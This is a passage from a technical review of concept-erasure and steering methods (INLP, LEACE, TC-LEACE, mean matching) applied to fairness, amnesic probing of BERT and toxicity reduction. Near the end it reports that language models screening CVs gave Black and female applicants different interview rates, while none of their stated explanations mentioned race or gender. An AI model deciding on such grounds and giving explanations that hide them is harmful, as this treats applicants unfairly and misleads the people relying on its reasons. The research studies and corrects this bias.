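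They divide what an image shows into features caused by the disease and features caused by group membership, such as the pixels of a skin lesion and the color of the skin around it. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of y once the disease features are known. The argument then has three steps:

1. Removing z makes a difference only if an ordinary model would have encoded it. An ideal model keeps only what helps to predict y, so the training data must be biased.
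2. Removing z is harmless only if the group features are useless for predicting y in the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. If both datasets come from the same distribution, they can't differ in this way, so removal is either pointless or harmful.

An invented example shows how removing the attribute can do harm. Suppose a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that 40% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. A patient with the shadow is ill with probability 67% in group A and 25% in group B. If the groups are equally large and the model may not use the group, its best estimate for a patient with the shadow is 50% in either group. Making the model's input fully independent of the group would do even more harm, because the shadow is more common in group A and would have to be at least partly removed too.

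The first step assumes an idealized model that keeps only the information needed for its predictions. Real networks may also keep useless information about z. Removing that information could be harmless, but it wouldn't give the hospital better predictions than an ideal model trained without the constraint.

Jones and colleagues tested whether removing the attribute makes decisions fairer in 660 training runs on chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes, covering eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test images came from a random split of the same data, adversarial removal either lowered each group's accuracy or left it about the same in all eleven combinations.

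They then damaged one group's training data and tested on undamaged data. In one version they corrupted images, in another they dropped some images to change how common the disease appeared, and in a third they changed labels. Removing z helped the damaged group only when the images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart, and it brought little benefit in the other two versions. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removing z made predictions substantially worse for both, perhaps because the traces of z were entangled with signs of disease.

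The results on tweets fit this account. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained on tweets with an 80/20 skew, INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Their original classifier became more accurate as the skew increased, so the test tweets evidently had the same skew. Shen and colleagues tested on balanced tweets, where relying on dialect no longer helps, and INLP raised accuracy from 72.3% to 73.3%.

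An owner might therefore remove z, hoping that a bias in the training data will be absent later. Jones and colleagues point out that this is difficult to test on real data because it requires an unbiased test set. Anyone who had such a set could train on it instead of removing z.

### What remains among people with the same label

An owner who knows the task can try to remove z within each class of y, as the modified INLP does. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worked out a version of LEACE for this purpose. They are concerned with privacy, as when a hospital shares the vectors of its X-rays so that others can detect one disease, but wants the vectors to reveal nothing else about the patients. Recipients may still infer z from the disease if the two are associated, but the hospital wants to keep the vectors from revealing z among patients with the same diagnosis.

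The eight applicants show how LEACE can miss this. As before, y records whether someone has a steady job, which three people in group A and one in group B have. LEACE turns (a, b) into (b, b), leaving only b, which averages 0 in both groups. But group B's average is higher than group A's both among people with a job (1 versus 0.33) and among people without one (−0.33 versus −1).

This follows from splitting the covariance by class. Let q be the share of people with y = 1, let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of h and z within the two classes, let m₁ and m₀ be the classes' mean vectors, and let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of group A in them:

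Cov(h, z) = q · c₁ + (1 − q) · c₀ + q(1 − q) · (m₁ − m₀) · (s₁ − s₀)

LEACE makes the left side zero. If y and z are associated and h still separates the classes linearly, the last term is not zero, so c₁ and c₀ can't both be zero. For the applicants, the last term is 1/8 and the other two add up to −1/8. SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the covariance with y, has the same problem.

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), a method from He and colleagues, is the smallest linear change that makes both c₁ and c₀ zero. The owner needs y and z to compute it, but can then apply a single matrix to everybody. For the applicants, it keeps only a + b, which averages 2 for people with a job and −2 for people without one, in both groups. A lender can then predict job status correctly for seven people, compared with six after LEACE. However, the overall group means differ again, by as much as the groups'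 difference in employment implies.

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The variable y is a collapsed lung, and z is a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The vectors come from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Each score is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

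| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier detects collapsed lungs | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| The same, for collapsed lungs without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| The same, for collapsed lungs with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Attacker detects the tube from h | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker who knows the diagnosis detects the tube among patients who share it | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

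(The second and third rows compare these patients with people who have neither condition.)

LEACE passes the usual checks. A linear classifier scores exactly 0.5 when trained and tested on the data used to compute LEACE, and the attacker's 0.804 is below the 0.886 that anyone could reach from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still detect the tube. TC-LEACE doesn't stop this attacker either, because its guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, but it avoids about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss on the task.

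The third row bears most directly on fairness, although He and colleagues did not set out to measure it. In the original vectors, treated patients are slightly easier to recognize than untreated ones, presumably because the tube helps identify them. After LEACE, they are much harder to recognize. To make the average scores of patients with and without a tube equal, LEACE had to lower the scores of treated patients, most of whom are ill. Erasing z from the whole population thus created a larger difference between people with the same y than it removed. A nonlinear classifier was less affected, losing only 0.021 overall.

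Shifting each group so that the means agree, as LEACE does when it knows everybody's z, can increase leakage within classes. Among applicants with a steady job, the first number averages 1.67 in group A and 1 in group B. The shift changes these averages to 0.67 and 2, which doubles the difference. On the X-rays, a shift of this kind raised the attacker's score within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder.

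TC-LEACE is less useful when y and z are only weakly associated. He and colleagues tested it on 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities' faces. They had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the part of the linear classifier's loss that comes from comparing people across groups. It reduced this part by about two thirds in the third of pairs with the strongest association, but the reduction over all the pairs was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

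### Where demographic parity is the aim

Comparing people with the same y makes sense only if y is trustworthy. The bank in the postcode example had approved 60% of one group and 20% of the other. If y records those approvals, a model that perfectly copies them satisfies equalized odds, since it makes no errors in either group. But it fails demographic parity because it approves the two groups at different rates. An owner who believes the past decisions were discriminatory may therefore want h to be independent of z, and may accept lower accuracy on y because the aim is partly to depart from those decisions.

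The other argument for independence is that it covers tasks the owner doesn't know about, whereas TC-LEACE would need labels for everything vendors might predict. Cerrato and colleagues consider this division of labor between owner and vendor the only advantage unique to fair representation learning. For a single decision, they suggest methods that are easier to understand. If the decision-maker may use z, adjusting the finished decisions is provably optimal.

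A change in the population can still undo the guarantee. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can ensure demographic parity when the population may change, unless the representation is useless for classification. If a rule accepts some values of h and rejects others, then in a new population everyone in group A might have an accepted value and everyone in group B a rejected one. The owner therefore needs to know which people vendors will make predictions about, though not what they will predict.

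## Removing a concept to find out whether a model uses it

The owners in the earlier sections removed z so that nobody could use it later. From 2020 on, researchers also removed concepts from trained models to find out whether the models were using them. They usually start with a probe, which is the same as an attacker except that its success is now treated as information about the model rather than as a leak.

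A probe alone can't show that a model uses z. A probe on the eight applicants predicts the group correctly for six of them. Suppose one lender grants a loan whenever the first number in h is positive, and another whenever the second number is. Both receive the same h, so the probe's result is the same for both. If we set everyone's first number to zero, the first lender stops lending, while the second makes the same decisions. Only the first lender was using the part of h that reveals the group.

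In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this reasoning into a method for language models. They cite one study in which probes successfully predicted linguistically meaningless labels, and another in which models encoded properties that their task did not require.

Once researchers were removing concepts to test whether a model uses them, they began to study concepts that nobody wants to hide, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They could not use adversarial training for this, because retraining the encoder would produce a different model from the one under study. Accidentally removing other information along with the concept also became a more serious problem. A lender can accept losing a few points of accuracy for the sake of fairness, but in an experiment the drop in accuracy is the evidence that the model uses the concept, and losing other information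 could cause the same drop.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in sentences. BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word and revises it in twelve layers. An output layer then uses the final vector to score every word in the vocabulary. They applied INLP to the final vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to the unchanged output layer.

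They did this for six properties. Two were a word's part of speech, sorted either into 12 coarse classes, such as noun and determiner ("the" or "a"), or into 45 finer ones. The other four were the word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (its dependency label), the kind of name it belongs to, if any, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

Deleting hundreds of directions would harm almost any model, so the experiment had two controls. The first deleted the same number of random directions. If this does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. The second appended the correct label to each edited vector, as 32 extra numbers, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the loss.

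| Property | Probe's accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With the label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
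| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Before any removal, the output layer picked the right word 94% of the time. Accuracy was this high because the word was visible in the input.

The phrase properties show most clearly that information can be present without being used. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the effect of removal had an absolute value of about 0.09. With only six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the phrase properties are stronger evidence than the correlation.

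The evidence that the model uses dependency labels is much weaker than it first appears in the table. Accuracy fell by 87 points when INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. The evidence is stronger for coarse part of speech, where accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions. The recovery figures should be compared with a baseline above 94%, because appending the label to unedited vectors and retraining also raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

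Elazar and colleagues then hid each word from BERT, as in its training, which lowered its accuracy before any removal to 57%. Removing coarse part of speech brought accuracy down to 33%, compared with 55% when random directions were removed. For dependency labels, INLP and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%, so by the method's rule there was no evidence that BERT used them.

Removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of". Elazar and colleagues conclude that part of speech matters more for classes with few members. The removal itself could also produce this pattern, because the average vector of a small class lies close to the vectors of its most common words. Deleting what distinguishes determiners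 from other words may therefore delete much of what identifies "the".

### Repeating the experiment with smaller deletions

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with visible words and 18 coarse parts of speech, editing one layer of BERT at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found that layer 11 was the most important for part of speech when the words were visible. Probes, by contrast, detect part of speech most easily in earlier layers.

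*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the full procedure with both controls for three of the six properties. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, while mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12. The table gives word-prediction accuracy with visible words, which was again 94.1% before removal.

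| Removal | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. One of these was fine part of speech, which had easily passed this control in 2020. INLP removed 585 directions then and 765 this time, a difference Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attributed to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. Whether BERT appeared to use fine part of speech therefore depended on how many rounds a particular run of INLP took.

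With the newer methods, all three properties pass the control, but BERT seems to rely on them much less. Removing fine part of speech lowered accuracy by 80 points with INLP, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. For dependency labels, the losses were 85, 15 and 7 points. All three methods left a linear classifier with little or no advantage over guessing, so most of the loss with INLP came from damage to other information. The label control supports this, since giving back the dependency label raised accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

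The random control is still imperfect because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. In the version with hidden words, the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors (1 means they point the same way) was 0.81 after mean projection removed dependency labels, compared with 0.97 after removing 41 random directions. The larger change from mean projection might by itself explain the larger loss.

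The figures from this version allow a fairer comparison. Removing 240 random directions left a similarity of 0.83 and an accuracy of 54%. LEACE changed the vectors less for every property, with similarities between 0.86 and 0.93, yet accuracy fell further, to between 38% and 50%. LEACE must therefore have deleted something that mattered more to the model's accuracy than an average direction. These results come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from the additional runs they tried.

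### Erasing part of speech at every layer

When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers with the words visible, later layers rebuilt most of it, and probes there were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. INLP does too much damage for anyone to apply it at every layer, so Belrose and colleagues used LEACE. They call the procedure concept scrubbing:

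1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer for a sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their part-of-speech labels, and replace the vectors with the erased versions.
3. Run the layer on the erased vectors to get the input of the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer.

Fitting LEACE to all the layers of the original model at once would be simpler, but it may leave part of the concept in place. Suppose that in the original model, the vectors for nouns and verbs entering the second layer differ only in their first number. LEACE would delete that number. But once the first layer receives erased vectors, its outputs for nouns and verbs may differ in the second number instead, and the matrix fitted to the original model would not remove this difference.

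Belrose and colleagues tested seven language models that predict the next token (a word or word fragment), four from the Pythia family and three from Meta's LLaMA. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasure and another 4 million to measure its effect. A separate program labeled the parts of speech. For comparison, they also scrubbed with SAL, and they deleted random subspaces of the same size at every layer.

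The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text with the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only token frequencies, not context.

| Model | Original | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
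| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues read this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. They add that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only SAL, because SAL does more damage to other information.

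The same suspicion applies to LEACE. A model that had lost only part of speech should still predict at least as well as token frequencies do. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE, so the scrubbed vectors must have caused errors in later layers beyond those due to losing part of speech. LEACE makes the smallest linear change at each individual layer, but this doesn't guarantee the least damage after dozens of layers. The LLaMA results are easier to accept, since all three models still predicted much better than token frequencies do.

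Part of speech is also a broad concept, relevant to almost every word. Belrose and colleagues call for tests with much narrower concepts, and for checks on whether a model's behaviour changes as expected.

### When the concept is correlated with the task

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that a probe may pick up the wrong features even under ideal conditions. In their analysis, some numbers in h depend on the concept and the others on the task. A probe could predict z perfectly using only the numbers that depend on the concept.

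Here is an invented example with one number of each kind:

| z | Task number | Concept number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −3 |

The sign of the concept number always gives z. But many linear classifiers are trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A classifier that uses only the concept number has a margin of 1. Weighting the task number by 1 and the concept number by 2 raises the margin to 1.79. The task number helps because it agrees with z for the two people closest to the boundary, even though it is unrelated to z overall.

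INLP then deletes the direction (1, 2), which changes a person's task number from m to (4m − 2p)/5, where p is their concept number. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the task number is positive, so it ignored the concept before the deletion. Take two new people who both have a task number of 1, with concept numbers of 3 and −3. Their task numbers become −0.4 and 2, so the model now gives them opposite answers because of the concept it used to ignore. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing of the task and concept numbers.

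Mean projection and LEACE would not change the task number in this example, because its average is zero for both values of z. They lose this advantage when y and z are correlated overall, as they were when LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect.

To test the argument, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with a single value of z, so that the classifiers did not use the concept. One classifier recognized sentences that contradict each other, with z marking whether negation words such as "never" were present. Two others worked on tweets, with the author's gender or race as z, and a fourth worked on artificial text. Removing z should have had no effect on any of them.

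INLP nevertheless reduced their accuracy. Accuracy on the artificial text eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, however strongly y and z were correlated. It fell to the level of guessing on the contradiction task whenever y and z were correlated, and to below 60% on the tweets. Stopping early could make a classifier more sensitive to the concept. In one test on the artificial text, where y and z agreed for 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. At that point, changing only the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal.

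Under amnesic probing, all these classifiers would have appeared to use the concept. Removing random directions would not expose the error, since random directions rarely coincide with the features needed for the task. Giving the concept label z back to the classifier might expose it, because z can restore accuracy only to the extent that it predicts the task label y.

If y and z agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict z with 80% accuracy from the task features alone, so reducing its accuracy to 50% requires deleting those features too.

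### Vectors that no sentence produces

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both ways an edit can fail. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes another property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and had it choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They tested the edited vectors with separate classifiers, trained on data in which the two properties were independent. After a perfect removal, these classifiers should give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. If a classifier still gives "singular" a probability of 90%,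 which is 0.4 away from an even split, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Canby and colleagues compared removal with methods that replace a property by its opposite, turning a singular subject into a plural one. One of these, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector to the other side of their boundaries. Three others use the gradients of a nonlinear probe. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

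| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE (removes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (replaces) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods (replace) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

INLP and R-LACE were also the least reliable methods in nearly all the other layers. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but with most settings of AlterRep, it chose wrong almost every time. Replacing singular with plural produced the particular wrong answer we would expect if BERT uses the subject's number, which is more informative than a loss of accuracy after removal.

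Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of removal itself. English has no form of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural, so no sentence produces the vector that removing number is supposed to create. The classifiers used to evaluate the result were not trained on vectors like it.

This explanation also casts doubt on the completeness scores. A classifier that gave "singular" a probability of 95% for every erased vector would reveal nothing about the subject, yet completeness would be only 0.1. The property could therefore have been removed despite the low scores. The scores do show that a classifier trained on ordinary vectors can respond oddly to erased ones, and the rest of BERT may do the same because it was also trained on ordinary vectors.

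A model can fail after an erasure without having used the concept. Suppose a lender multiplies each applicant's second number by the absolute value of the first and lends if the result is above 0.5. For the eight applicants, this gives the same decisions as using the second number alone, and all eight are correct. The lender ignores the sign of the first number, which is where the groups differ, and absolute values of 1 and 3 occur equally often in both groups.

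Mean projection sets the first number to zero, so every product is zero, nobody gets a loan, and only four of the eight decisions are still correct. The rule had worked only because the first number was never close to zero, and the erasure made it zero for everybody. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the lender had relied on the group. LEACE, which replaces the first number with the second, would have left all eight decisions unchanged, so a second method can sometimes expose this kind of damage.

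Canby and colleagues did not test *LEACE* or mean projection, but more precise or more powerful methods do not fully solve the problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a stronger, nonlinear edit may remove more of a concept but also do more collateral damage.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE to estimate the effect of a concept, but only on its disease dataset. A patient can lack a symptom, whereas the benchmark's other concepts, such as gender and occupation, change from one value to another and have no natural "absent" state.

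With Saillenfest's method, an experimenter can remove a concept and then replace it by reversing the steps as if the person belonged to the other group. In the earlier example with one number, this changes −1 in group A to −3, a value that the rest of the model has received as input before.

### Experiments in 2026

Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to behaviour that has little to do with grammar. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses two strengths of removal to test whether a model's descriptions of its own risk-taking depend on the same internal information as its choices. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) takes the direction of the edit from the gradient of the model's output layer instead of from a trained probe, which could pick up features the model does not use.

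*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) shows how a more specific prediction can help distinguish removing a concept the model uses from damaging the model in general. The experiments use descriptions of someone putting objects into boxes or taking them out. If a model marks an object as removed and relies on that mark, erasing the mark should make the object reappear in its answer while the other objects stay where they were. The researchers therefore scored the target object and the other objects separately, using 100 examples per operation that the model had answered correctly before the edits. For objects put into a box, edits at a few early layers made the model leave out the target and keep the rest, a selective change that general damage would be unlikely to produce.

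A removal that has little effect on a model's behavior can also be hard to interpret. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studied text that the small model Pythia-70M had memorized. Deleting the direction a probe used to recognize this text reduced the probe's signal at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text. The probability of each memorized token fell by at most 11%. The paper concludes that the direction the probe reads is separate from whatever produces the recitation. But the signal partly returned two layers later, so the experiment can't rule out that the model rebuilt the information and then used it.

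Even a clean removal tests only whether a model needs the information to produce a behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains. To test whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, researchers use activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another.

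## Removing or shifting a concept to change what a model does

Amnesic probing treats a change in a model's output as evidence about the model, but steering aims to change the output, so that the model writes different text or makes a different decision. Researchers steer a language model by editing h while the model is running and passing the result to its unchanged later layers. Erasure is not always the right edit for this. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that erasing the distinction between toxic and harmless text may lead a model to write more toxic text than before, so its owner would prefer to move every vector to the harmless side.

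### From equal means to a shift

LEACE makes the groups' means equal and may move everybody to do it. Singh and colleagues leave group B where it is and move group A onto it. They consider affine changes, which multiply h by a matrix and then add a fixed vector. Write m_A and m_B for the group means. Any affine change that gives group A the mean of group B has the form:

h ← m_B + W (h − m_A)

Its average squared size within group A is:

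‖m_B − m_A‖² + average of ‖(W − I)(h − m_A)‖²

The first term is the same for every matrix W, and the second is zero when W is the identity matrix I. The smallest change is therefore a plain shift, h ← h + m_B − m_A, which Singh and colleagues call mean matching. People had already been steering models by adding such vectors, and this result gave them a justification.

For the eight applicants, mean matching subtracts 2 from the first number of everyone in group A. The variant of LEACE for an owner who knows everyone's z subtracts 1 from that number in group A and adds 1 to it in group B. The two results differ only by a shift of (1, 0) for all eight people. This shift makes no difference to a lender who trains a new classifier on h, but a language model's later layers have fixed weights, so their output depends on where the vectors end up. With toxicity as the concept, LEACE would leave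 the two groups' common mean between toxic and harmless, while mean matching would put it on the harmless side.

Equal means stop only linear classifiers. In the earlier example with group A at −1 and 1 and group B at −3 and 3, both means are zero, so mean matching does nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second version that also makes the groups' covariance matrices, S_A and S_B, equal. It uses the same formula with:

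W = S_A^(−1/2) · ( S_A^(1/2) · S_B · S_A^(1/2) )^(1/2) · S_A^(−1/2)

For a single number, W is the standard deviation of group B divided by that of group A. Here it is 3, so −1 moves to −3, 1 moves to 3, and the groups become identical. If both groups follow bell curves, this is also the way of turning group A's distribution into group B's that moves the vectors the smallest average squared distance.

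The second version also addresses Gonen and Goldberg's finding that words with the same stereotype still cluster after a projection. Once the groups' means and covariances match, the average squared distance between two random members of the same group equals that between two random members of different groups. Because this holds only on average, a vector's closest neighbours could still come mostly from its own group.

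Saillenfest's nonlinear method erases a concept and can then reverse the steps for the other group. In practice, it stays close to mean matching. Its first step centres each group on its median, so most of the movement from one group to the other is along the difference between the means, and later steps refine it.

### Bias and toxicity after steering

Singh and colleagues tested both versions on the biographies, moving men's vectors onto women's. To choose which vectors to move, they used a small neural network that predicted each person's gender with 96.8% accuracy. They then trained a new profession classifier and measured the gap in true-positive rates, as the INLP and LEACE papers did.

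| Edit | BERT: gap, accuracy | GPT-2: gap, accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.143, 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137, 79.7% | 0.093, 67.0% | 0.133, 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.139, 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.093, 78.5% | 0.070, 66.0% | 0.085, 78.3% |

Mean matching and LEACE give nearly the same results, as expected, since both only make the means equal. Matching the covariances as well reduces the gap by 40% to 58% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also breaks up the clusters, so that about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours share its gender, which is what chance would give.

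On tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment, the extra step made little difference. Both versions of steering stopped the gap from growing as the training data became more skewed. Accuracy fell from 75.1% with balanced data to 63.5% when 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive.

For toxicity, they fitted both versions to comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They edited the last internal vector of GPT-2 each time the model chose its next token, but only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. The model completed 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and an automatic classifier scored the completions.

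| Method | Average score of the most toxic completion | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| DExperts, a method that uses additional models | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. Steering did about as well as further training, without changing any weights, but DExperts did better on all three measures. Singh and colleagues suggest that their method suffers because they fitted it to the vectors at the end of complete comments but applied it at every step of an unfinished text.

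The paper cites the gender directions of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the attacker experiments of Elazar and Goldberg, INLP and LEACE. It also compares its results with a fairness method that adjusts finished predictions, but it does not cite Dwork, Zemel or the fair encoders. Simai and colleagues do connect steering to fairness research, listing affine steering after older work that "repaired" data by aligning the groups' distributions.

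### Race and gender in job screening

Fairness was again the goal in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, this time for decisions made by language models. Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They used 111 real CVs and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every CV appears in each group, so differences in qualifications cannot explain a gap in interview rates.

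Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts, these instructions kept the average gaps small. Adding a description of the employer from Meta's careers page brought the gaps back, and they always favored Black and female applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. In settings with a significant gap, the researchers found no explanation of a model's decision that mentioned race or gender.

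Editing vectors requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks tried it only on four models with public weights. They first collected the models' vectors for a separate set of artificial prompts. For race and for gender, they took the difference between the two group means, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a vector u of length 1. They then applied this edit for each attribute, at every token and in every layer:

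h ← h − (h · u − b) u

The number b is halfway between the two groups' average values of h · u. When the data are not centred, mean projection would use 0 instead, which deletes the component. This worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is closer to the values that the later layers normally receive.

Unlike LEACE, the formula does not guarantee equal group means. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1) and the two numbers have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives the direction (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5), which a linear classifier could still use. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by the interview decisions instead.

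The next table gives the gaps with the description of Meta, in percentage points and averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favor Black or female applicants. In the last column, there are no names, and the CV mentions membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a predominantly white one.

| Model | Race, before and after | Gender, before and after | Race suggested by college, before and after |
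|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.5 | 2.3, 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 2.6, 0.7 | 7.6, −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1 | 2.6, 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 6.8, 2.4 | 7.6, −1.0 |

The college results are the most impressive because deleting names from the CVs would not have helped. The directions came from artificial prompts with explicit signs of race, yet they still worked on real CVs that indicated race indirectly. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that their edit transferred poorly to new prompts.

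The paper's claim that the remaining gaps are always below 2.5% is true of the averages but not of every instruction. For Gemma-3 12B, one instruction left a gap of 5.4 points in favor of women and another left a gap of 3.2 points in favor of men, which partly cancel in the average. Each instruction had about 220 decisions per group, so gaps of a point or less amount to one or two CVs.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. Mistral's acceptance rates went from 34% for white applicants and 46% for Black applicants to about 33% for both. Gemma-3 12B's went from 48% and 59% to 67% for both. The paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but a gap can be closed without raising both rates. Nobody had judged which applicants deserved an interview, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general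 knowledge, fell by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and less than half a point for each of the other two models.

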